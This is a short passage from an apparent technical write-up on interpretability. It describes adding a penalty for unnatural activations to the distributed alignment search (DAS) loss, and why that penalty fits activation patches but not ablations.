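To exclude such directions, the objective needs a term that measures something other than the output. Grant and colleagues added their penalty for unnatural activations to the DAS loss as a second weighted term. The same penalty could be applied to the patches in a joint search, but not directly to the ablations, because an activation without the concept may have no natural counterpart to serve as the target.
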